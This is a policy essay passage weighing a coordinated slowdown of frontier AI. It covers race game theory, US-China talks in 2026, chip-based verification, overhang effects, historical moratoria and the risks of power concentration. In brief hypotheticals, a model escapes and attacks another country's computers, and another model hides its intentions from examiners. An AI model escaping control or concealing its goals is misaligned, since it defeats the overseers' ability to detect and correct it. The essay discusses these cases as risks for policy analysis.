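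Grace describes an arms race between two countries that each own ten units of wealth. Building weapons costs one unit, and a country with more weapons than the other takes everything the other owns. If only one country arms, it gains nine units and its rival loses ten. If both arm, each loses one, and if neither does, their wealth stays the same. Each country is better off arming whatever its rival does, because it gains nine units instead of none if the rival doesn't arm, and loses one instead of ten if the rival does. So both countries arm and end up poorer than if neither had, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

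Carlsmith thinks the race to superintelligence may be different, because the winner can die along with everyone else. In his example of two countries, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country wins the race and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, both have time for safety work and the eventual risk is only 10%.

He doesn't put numbers on the worlds in which humanity survives, but the comparison needs some. Suppose a world led by your country is worth 100 points, one led by the rival 50, the mixed world that follows if neither rushes 75, and extinction 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. Your country's expected scores are then:

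| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 67.5 | 20 |
| You rush | 50 | 35 |

If the rival rushes, you do better by rushing too, since 35 is more than 20. But if the rival holds back, you do better by holding back too, since a 90% chance of a mixed world beats a 50% chance of leading. The rival faces the same table if it believes its own system would be the safer one. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either could catch a hare alone. Once both sides are holding back, neither wants to change, but unfortunately the same is true once both are rushing.

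So a country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

67.5p + 20(1 − p) > 50p + 35(1 − p),

or when p is above about 46%. Your country doesn't need to be certain of the rival, but it can't assume the worst either. Carlsmith warns that such assumptions can fulfil themselves, because a government that announces that its rival will never slow down gives the rival a reason not to.

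The result also depends on how bad it would be if the rival won. If a world led by the rival is worth 20 points instead of 50, and the mixed world is worth 60, your country should hold back only if it is at least 84% sure that the rival will too. If the rival-led world is worth less than about 11 points, rushing is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

On the other hand, two hurried projects may be more dangerous than one. Suppose both countries launched their systems and the combined risk was 80%, as it would be if the risks were independent. Rushing against a rival that rushes would then be worth only 15 points, less than the 20 from holding back. Each country should then hold back regardless of what the other does, even without an agreement.

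### What happens when one side doesn't believe in the danger

Suppose a country's leaders think all three of Carlsmith's risks are half as large, at 25%, 30% and 5%. Rushing alone is now worth 75 points, compared with 71 for mutual restraint. If the rival rushes, rushing is worth 55 points and restraint is worth 35. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries would still gain from an enforceable agreement.

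If the leaders think there is no danger, they have no reason to want an agreement. Rushing alone is worth 100 points, while mutual restraint and a mutual race are worth 75 each, and restraint also delays the benefits.

One sceptical government is enough to start a race, because a rival that fears extinction can see that the sceptic will rush. The rival then scores 20 points if it holds back and 35 if it rushes, so it rushes too. Persuading the sceptic that the danger is real would therefore do more good than any promise from the side that already believes it. The two sides don't need to agree on an exact probability. With these scores, mutual restraint is stable as long as both think that building first carries a risk of at least about 30% and that going slowly would cut the risk to a fifth of that.

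### Holding back alone

A developer that is ahead can slow down without anyone's agreement, but it gains only the few months before its rivals catch up. If several developers race to get ahead so that they can slow down later, they may use up the time they hoped to gain.

A country that drops out still faces the danger from everyone else. In the table, a country that drops out while its rival rushes falls from 35 points to 20. It could make up the difference by publishing safety research that the rival uses, but only if that research cut the rival's risk from 60% to 30%.

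Grace gives an example in which a careful AI developer does best by dropping out of the race. Its rival puts all its effort into capability and none into safety. Misaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Half of the careful developer's safety work also benefits the rival. In her model, the careful developer should work only on safety, although this leaves it no chance of winning, because its work can get the rival halfway to full safety, and winning by neglecting safety would be more dangerous. Grace warns that the answer changes with the assumptions, and the most doubtful one here is that a reckless rival would bother to use the research.

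Companies within one country can escape the problem through a law that binds them all. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this, because governments already forbid some kinds of research, such as work on chemical weapons, and serious enforcement deters most people. But a national law doesn't bind foreign developers, and a strict enough one may let them take the lead.

A powerful group of countries could instead try to impose restraint on the rest. In 2024 Amodei proposed that democracies secure a clear advantage by controlling the supply of chips, then offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support them. This requires less trust than a treaty, but it gives the excluded countries a strong reason to build their own chips and hide how they use them. Others hope the threat of sabotage will restrain every country, since each could attack a rival's most advanced project. Carlsmith thinks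 such a balance would be dangerously unstable, because it would fail as soon as one country found a good defence.

### Washington, Beijing and London in 2026

TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that within two days of Amodei's September essay, China had dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". The same essay called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world, so officials in Beijing could read it as a request that China stay in second place. The foreign ministry's spokesman complained about confrontation and "malicious competition" but, at least in the remarks TechRadar quotes, didn't deny that advanced AI is dangerous, so a proposal that treated China as an equal might get a better answer. Grace pointed out in 2022 that if fear of China is all that stops the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that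 both countries do so.

Donald Trump's response was a worse sign for an agreement. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". He also blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. A leader who sees a prize for the winner and little danger to both sides will want to rush regardless of what the other side does.

The two governments are still talking. In May, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI safeguards in Beijing but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September they agreed in Washington to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would count. The White House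 calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) says "AI".

Before the next summit, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also let the two countries share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, but it may help a future slowdown mainly by giving both governments the same evidence. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, a prompt and honest report could do more to convince Beijing of the danger than a speech from an American executive. A late or incomplete report would make Beijing less convinced.

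At that summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This shows that they can agree to limit how they use AI, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept a limit on capability, because neither gives up much by making the promise and outsiders would find compliance very hard to check.

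American chip policy points the other way. Three days before the summit, the US government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. These restrictions slow only China, and they support its suspicion that American talk of safety is about staying ahead.

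Britain is trying a wider forum. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
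- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these would limit capability, which should make the compact easier to sign. The independent checks would help a later slowdown most, because a country that has never let outsiders examine its models is unlikely to start in a crisis. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but its agreements aren't legally binding, and Trump has just rejected global regulation.

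The gap in computing power between the United States and China also affects the chance of agreement. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares two sites rather than national totals, but if the national gap is anywhere near as large, the United States could slow down for a while without losing its lead.

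A lead can also make a country less willing to slow down. Suppose the United States would win a race four times out of five. With the original scores, racing against a China that also races is now worth 44 points to the United States, and it should hold back only if it is at least 58% sure that China will. China would need to be only about 26% sure that the United States will hold back, because it expects to lose the race anyway. On these assumptions, China should want a mutual slowdown more than the United States does, provided that it believes in the danger and that the slowdown doesn't just keep it in second place.

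### What inspectors can check

Governments will trust an agreement more if they can check whether the others are keeping it. Computing power is the easiest thing to check, because the most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as TSMC in Taiwan, which makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands, which builds the machines TSMC uses. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need so much electricity.

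Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and compare the total with sales records. Manufacturers could make chips that report their location or connect only to approved chips, which would stop someone from quietly joining many small groups of chips into a large one. Inspectors would find it harder to tell what a data centre is doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. One proposal is for the hardware to keep a tamper-proof record of each training run, which inspectors could compare with what the developer declared.

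A country could still throw the inspectors out. Carlsmith mentions the idea of building approved data centres where the other parties could destroy them if the agreement collapsed. That might make cheating less tempting, but an attack on a data centre could start a war.

Better algorithms are much harder to control than computing power. A new training method may fit in a short document, and a small team can develop it without a large building or unusual electricity use. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so limits on computing power slow them down. But to be confident that nobody in the world was doing this research in secret, governments would need a degree of surveillance that Carlsmith considers frightening in itself.

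A slowdown gets weaker with time because a secret project can keep finding ways to do more with the chips it has while the leader stands still. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. The more recent estimate of a sixfold fall each year makes the problem more urgent. The table shows how long a rival would take to catch up with a leader that had stopped completely.

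| Rival's share of the leader's compute | Requirement halves every 8 months | Requirement falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 7% | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 1% | 4.4 years | 2.6 years |

These times are uncertain. The 2024 estimate had a range of 5 to 14 months, so a rival with 1% of the compute could take anywhere from about three to eight years to catch up. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, since fewer people would work on capability, with fewer chips for experiments. AI systems that do research could speed it up again.

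Suspected cheating can damage an agreement as much as actual cheating. If two governments each assume the other is secretly improving its algorithms, each will probably start its own secret programme, and both will want to leave the agreement first. Carlsmith still thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building a catastrophic system, but he is much more doubtful about a pause lasting decades.

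It is easier for rival countries to agree to stop developing AI than to agree on when to resume. Within one country, a company can show its methods to a regulator that keeps them secret from competitors, but rival countries have no regulator that they both trust. If the United States had to prove to an international body that its next model was safe, it would probably have to reveal how the model works, and it would expect any Chinese staff to pass this on. The leaked methods could then help secret projects catch up sooner.

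### Technologies that people have held back

Past agreements lasted longest when few people could break them and those people had little to gain by it.

In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. The pause held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, replaced most of it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Few laboratories could do the work, it had hardly any commercial value yet, and many of the researchers depended on public grants. The pause also lasted only months and had a clear way to end. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they have billions of dollars at stake.

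**Human cloning and germline editing.** Thirty years after the birth of Dolly the sheep, nobody is known to have cloned a person. Many countries forbid it, and Grace notes that they reached similar positions without much explicit coordination. Most people find the idea repugnant, and a country gains no quick advantage from it. The rule against creating children from edited embryos has been less secure, because a small team can break it. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, broke it in 2018, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Punishment may be enough when the harm is limited to a few children, but it would be useless after an extinction.

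The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, with inspectors checking the work. It helped that armies had found chemical weapons less useful than other arms, and that factories and stockpiles are fairly easy to inspect. The treaty worked less well against states that lied. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators later found that its air force had gone on using chemical weapons. The earlier ban on biological weapons did much worse. It had no effective system of inspection, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years after signing it. AI chips are fairly easy to count, as chemical stockpiles are, but secret research on algorithms is more like the Soviet programme and would be harder to detect.

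Nuclear safeguards are an example of how an agreement can slow a technology down for decades even when some countries break it. Countries that promise not to build nuclear weapons let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency track their uranium and plutonium. This works fairly well because a bomb needs rare materials that are difficult to produce in secret. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 might have them by the 1970s.

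But the nuclear treaty let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it, and they had good reason to stop others from getting it. A slowdown in AI would require the leading countries to hold themselves back. This may be one reason an expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the Cold War arms treaties.

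## What a slowdown could make worse

Even if the leading countries agreed to slow down and kept their word, people would die waiting for better medicine. Critics expect other harms too, including some that would make AI itself more dangerous.

### The jump after a pause

During a pause, manufacturers keep making better chips and researchers keep finding better training methods. These improvements build up into an overhang, and the first developer to start a large training run afterwards can use them all at once.

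A pause that only forbids training more capable models could lead to a larger jump in capability when it ends, because methods and hardware could keep improving. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a sixth each year, and the compute a developer can afford doubles each year, then two years would bring a 36-fold gain from methods and a fourfold gain from hardware. The first model trained after a two-year pause would have 144 times the effective compute of the last one before it. Without the pause, developers releasing a model every six months would have reached the same level in four steps of about 3.5 times each.

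The new model is no more capable than the one developers would have built by then without a pause. The pause does harm because nobody has seen the three models in between, which might have revealed faults while they were still small. If capability rises 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the two-year jump is 28 points, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in 2023, thinks almost all the danger of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps like this, because people have too little time to notice a fault and correct it. If she is right, a pause that ends this way could be worse than no pause.

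If gw is right that OpenAI's pretraining was catching up after two poor years, the company has already gone through a small slowdown followed by a catch-up. The best capability scores had not shown a matching jump by August 2026, but reinforcement learning had kept raising them in the meantime. A general pause would stop gains from reinforcement learning too, so more delayed progress would arrive when the pause ended.

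The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. By the earlier rough estimate, Dean and Larsen's limit on research compute would slow the search for better methods by a factor of 1.8, or 3.3 if AI systems do most of the research. The table shows how much effective compute would build up in two years.

| What the pause covers | Affordable hardware doubles each year | Hardware stays the same |
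|---|---|---|
| New frontier models only | 144 times | 36 times |
| Research compute too, with people doing most of the research | 29 times | 7 times |
| Research compute too, with AI doing most of the research | 12 times | 3 times |

The figures in the top row may be too low, because developers could use the chips freed by the pause to test new methods. Belrose adds that most proposals would not restrict hardware research, since chips have many other uses. Cheaper chips would also let people run existing models for longer on each problem, so capability would rise somewhat even during the pause.

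Governments could lift the limit in steps. Suppose they allowed effective compute to rise fourfold as soon as the pause ended and fourfold again every three months. Developers would need about 15 months to use up the 144-fold overhang, because methods and chips would keep improving. Each step would be only slightly larger than the steps before the pause. Regulators would have to enforce the steps with ability tests or a measure such as pretraining loss, rather than by counting operations.

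Belrose expects politicians to lift a pause quickly or haphazardly rather than on a careful schedule. That is a good reason to write the schedule into the rule that imposes the pause. The standing system that Carlsmith prefers would do this automatically, because it would require developers to get approval for each new level of capability.

### Work that moves elsewhere

Belrose also expected a pause in a few Western countries to move AI research to worse places. Illegal laboratories could rent computing power abroad, and the researchers who cared least about safety could work remotely for companies in countries without a pause. Those countries would encourage investment, hoping to get ahead. Safety researchers in the countries that had paused might need official approval for any work that could also improve capability.

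Restrictions sometimes make scientists move. In 2001, while the US government was deciding whether to fund research on human embryonic stem cells, the biologist Roger Pedersen left California for Cambridge. But he moved to a country that regulated such work, since Britain required a licence for research on embryos. Frontier AI is also harder to move than a biology laboratory, because it needs enormous data centres.

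Decker (2026) expects that if the leading AI companies paused now, others would catch up and companies would take more risks. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, he argues that companies can reduce the danger by spending more on monitoring or by delaying when a risky situation arises, but only if they have a lead and some market power. Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

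Decker was criticising people who want companies to stop immediately, whatever their rivals do. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) defends a more limited pause. A leading company would stop training frontier models, and perhaps stop small capability experiments too, but would resume if others didn't follow. It would move its researchers to alignment and product work instead of firing them.

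Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its rival. Its next model would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and the rival's would carry 15%, but safety research halves both risks every two years. If the leader stops for good, the rival finishes three months later and the risk rises to 13.8%. If the leader pauses but resumes just in time to finish first, the risk falls to 9.2%. In this example, a pause reduces the risk only if the leader resumes before the rival can overtake it.

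The leader would have to judge whether its rival was about to pause, and Irving points out that companies don't usually act on such ambiguous evidence. The leader might also find reasons to resume early, since that is when it could make the most money.

### A pause that never ends

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. They might delay it openly, by repeatedly extending a temporary pause, or through safety rules so strict that nobody could satisfy them. He expected extensions because a model might hide its intentions even under close examination, so developers might need decades to prove that it was safe. Governments that feared a sudden jump from the overhang would also be reluctant to lift the pause.

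Barnett's historical examples give mixed evidence on whether temporary pauses last. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on some of its nuclear power, and it closed its last reactors in 2023. But it had decided to phase out nuclear power a decade before the accident and had only recently postponed the closures. Barnett also cites the halt to nuclear tests that began in 1958 as one that later became a treaty, but it collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, two years before the treaty. Barnett acknowledges that the 1974 pause in experiments combining DNA from different organisms ended quickly.

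Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of stopping AI development for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case he can never get warm again. She expects that if AI is as useful as its supporters believe, future people will remember that and start again. She finds it odd to assume they will be so much less able to act than we are.

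Grace explains why people would still want AI, but Barnett explains why they might be unable to lift the restrictions even if they wanted it. One of Grace's examples from 2022 supports Barnett. The US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines lasted about 30 years, even though people still knew that vaccines save lives. But most of the people dying of strep A lived in poor countries and could not vote in the United States, whereas American voters would want AI's medicines for themselves.

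Barnett's other arguments support Grace. He expects AI to make countries so rich that a worldwide pause lasting decades would probably take a world government to enforce. If the temptation to build AI is that strong, most pauses will end long before they become permanent. So a delay of ten or twenty years seems a realistic danger, but a permanent ban seems unlikely.

Suppose a two-year pause has a 10% chance of lasting 30 years. If other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of ending civilisation, the possible extra 28 years add about 0.3 percentage points to the expected risk. For someone who cares only about civilisation's survival, the pause would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by one percentage point. People alive now have more to lose from a longer delay. Over a fifth of them would die in those 28 years, so a 10% chance of the longer delay is equivalent to more than two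 percentage points of risk.

### Would the money come back?

A pause could also become very long because nobody would pay to restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues that only two fundamental forces drive AI progress, cheaper computing and growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the market, which can change quickly. A pause would therefore probably cause an AI winter, a long period with little funding, leaving only gradual improvements in chips to drive progress.

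A slowdown could cause large financial losses. Engelsberg Ideas' *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (2026) puts the total invested in American AI at more than $3.1 trillion, much of it borrowed on the basis of unproven revenues. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

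If their spending on chips kept growing at that rate, and the computing power per dollar doubled every two and a half years, the computing power they buy each year would grow tenfold in under three years. If spending stayed flat, the same growth would take more than eight years. So wolajacy is right that progress in hardware depends heavily on investment.

But investment can fall a long way without causing an AI winter. If a pause halved this year's planned spending, the four companies would still spend about 90% of what they spent in 2025. They could also keep selling access to existing models. The argument also leaves out better training methods, which Kaplan considers the main driver of recent progress, though researchers need money and chips to find them. AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, but eventually recovered both times.

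The boom may also end without a pause. In October, *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026) reported that Wall Street still expected AI to transform the economy but that investors were "pulling back funding". *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) quotes a Wall Street veteran who thought limits on the boom would be healthy and could make it last longer. The veteran was talking about a cooler market, and a legal ban on training would frighten lenders much more. Anthropic's shares rose the day it announced a six-week delay, which suggests investors can tolerate a short one.

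The investment argument also conflicts with the fear of an overhang. A large overhang requires companies to keep buying chips and paying researchers throughout the pause, while an AI winter requires them to stop. A critic can worry about both, but can't add their full harms together.

### Concentration of power

Enforcing a slowdown takes power, and whoever holds that power might abuse it. At a conference in November, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training. Max Hodak, the founder of a brain-implant company, replied that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

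The surveillance a ban needs depends largely on how long it lasts. Suppose training a dangerous model costs $1 billion today, methods improve sixfold a year and chips get cheaper at the rate above. The same model would cost about $16 million after two years and about $250,000 after four. Only a few organisations can spend a billion dollars without attracting notice, but millions of people could raise $250,000. If limits on research slowed the improvement in methods to twofold a year, the model would still cost about $20 million after four years. Fewer people could afford to train it, but inspectors would have to watch researchers more closely.

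Carlsmith thinks the most serious way restraint could do more harm than good is by concentrating power. He is less worried about national regulation, because a regulator can approve a product without making it. The US aviation authority, for example, certifies aircraft but doesn't build them, and manufacturers still compete. A company that drops out of the race doesn't concentrate power either.

An international agreement is more dangerous. If countries only agree to stop developing more powerful AI, inspectors mostly need to count chips. But if countries also want a way to approve new systems, someone has to examine how those systems work, and rival countries have no neutral body they would trust with their secrets. They could share everything in a single project, or let one country become strong enough to decide for the rest. In both cases, whoever approves powerful AI also controls it.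 Leaving out the approval process would avoid this, but would make a permanent ban more likely.

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring openness, and giving their powers an expiry date. These measures would help, but the bodies would still have to be strong enough to restrain the United States and China. Barnett worries that the effects of intrusive enforcement could outlast the pause. He points out that voters in the former East Germany still differ politically from those in the West, decades after reunification.

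Fast AI development also concentrates power, because the first company or government to reach superintelligence might dominate everyone else. A slowdown would give countries time to strengthen their courts, parliaments and other checks on power before anyone reached it. Even a government that didn't believe in misalignment could support a slowdown for this reason, especially if it expected a rival to get there first.

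### Dangers that grow while the world waits

Even if development of new models stopped, people could keep finding ways to use existing ones to design dangerous viruses, and defences might not improve fast enough to protect against them. Carlsmith's figure of 0.1% a year for existential risks other than AI could then be much too low.

Suppose the risk from AI is 20% and safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. If other risks stay at 0.1% a year and safe superintelligence would end them, a delay of about 30 years gives civilisation the best chance of survival. If those other risks start at 0.1% but double every year, the best delay is about four years, because by the fifth year waiting adds more risk than safety research removes.

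The rules of a pause can affect how quickly these other dangers grow. A pause that still allows specialised AI could help scientists develop vaccines and detect outbreaks. Governments could also restrict access to existing models that give dangerous biological advice. Carlsmith mentions rising biological risk as a reason for any pause to come earlier, before such models become more capable. He also expects the years just after safe superintelligence arrives to remain dangerous. If so, waiting loses less safety than the calculation assumes.

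Enforcing a slowdown could start a war if a country attacked a foreign data centre or feared that its own was about to be attacked. A badly run pause could also turn AI safety into a partisan issue. If voters thought a pause had raised prices or blocked useful products for no reason, governments might find it harder to impose another when the danger was greater.

### Harms that better rules could avoid

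Every effective slowdown makes people wait longer for whatever benefits only more capable AI can provide, and exposes them to other dangers in the meantime. Better rules can reduce these harms but not remove them. Any slowdown could also last longer than planned, and investors will probably put less money into products they expect to arrive later.

Most of the other harms depend on how the slowdown is designed. A large overhang results from leaving research and chips unrestricted and then lifting the limit all at once. Work is most likely to move to careless developers when one company or country stops unconditionally. A temporary pause is more likely to become permanent if nobody has said what would end it. An extreme concentration of power is most likely if one project or country takes control of everything.

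Grace thinks too much regulation is a tiny problem compared with too little, and that design mistakes will mostly cause unintended slowing. That is a fair description of a rule that blocks some harmless models. But an overhang followed by a sudden jump, or a rule that gives the lead to a more reckless developer, could increase the risk of extinction, which is what she most wants to prevent.

Some of the remedies also conflict. Limiting research shrinks the overhang but requires more surveillance, and an expiry date makes a permanent ban less likely but could release the overhang before anyone is ready. International approval gives developers a way to resume but may put the most powerful systems under the control of a single authority. These conflicts worsen as a pause goes on, because more progress builds up and more people have the means to break the rules. A pause of a year or two could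 probably avoid the worst of them, but one lasting decades would need institutions that nobody has designed.
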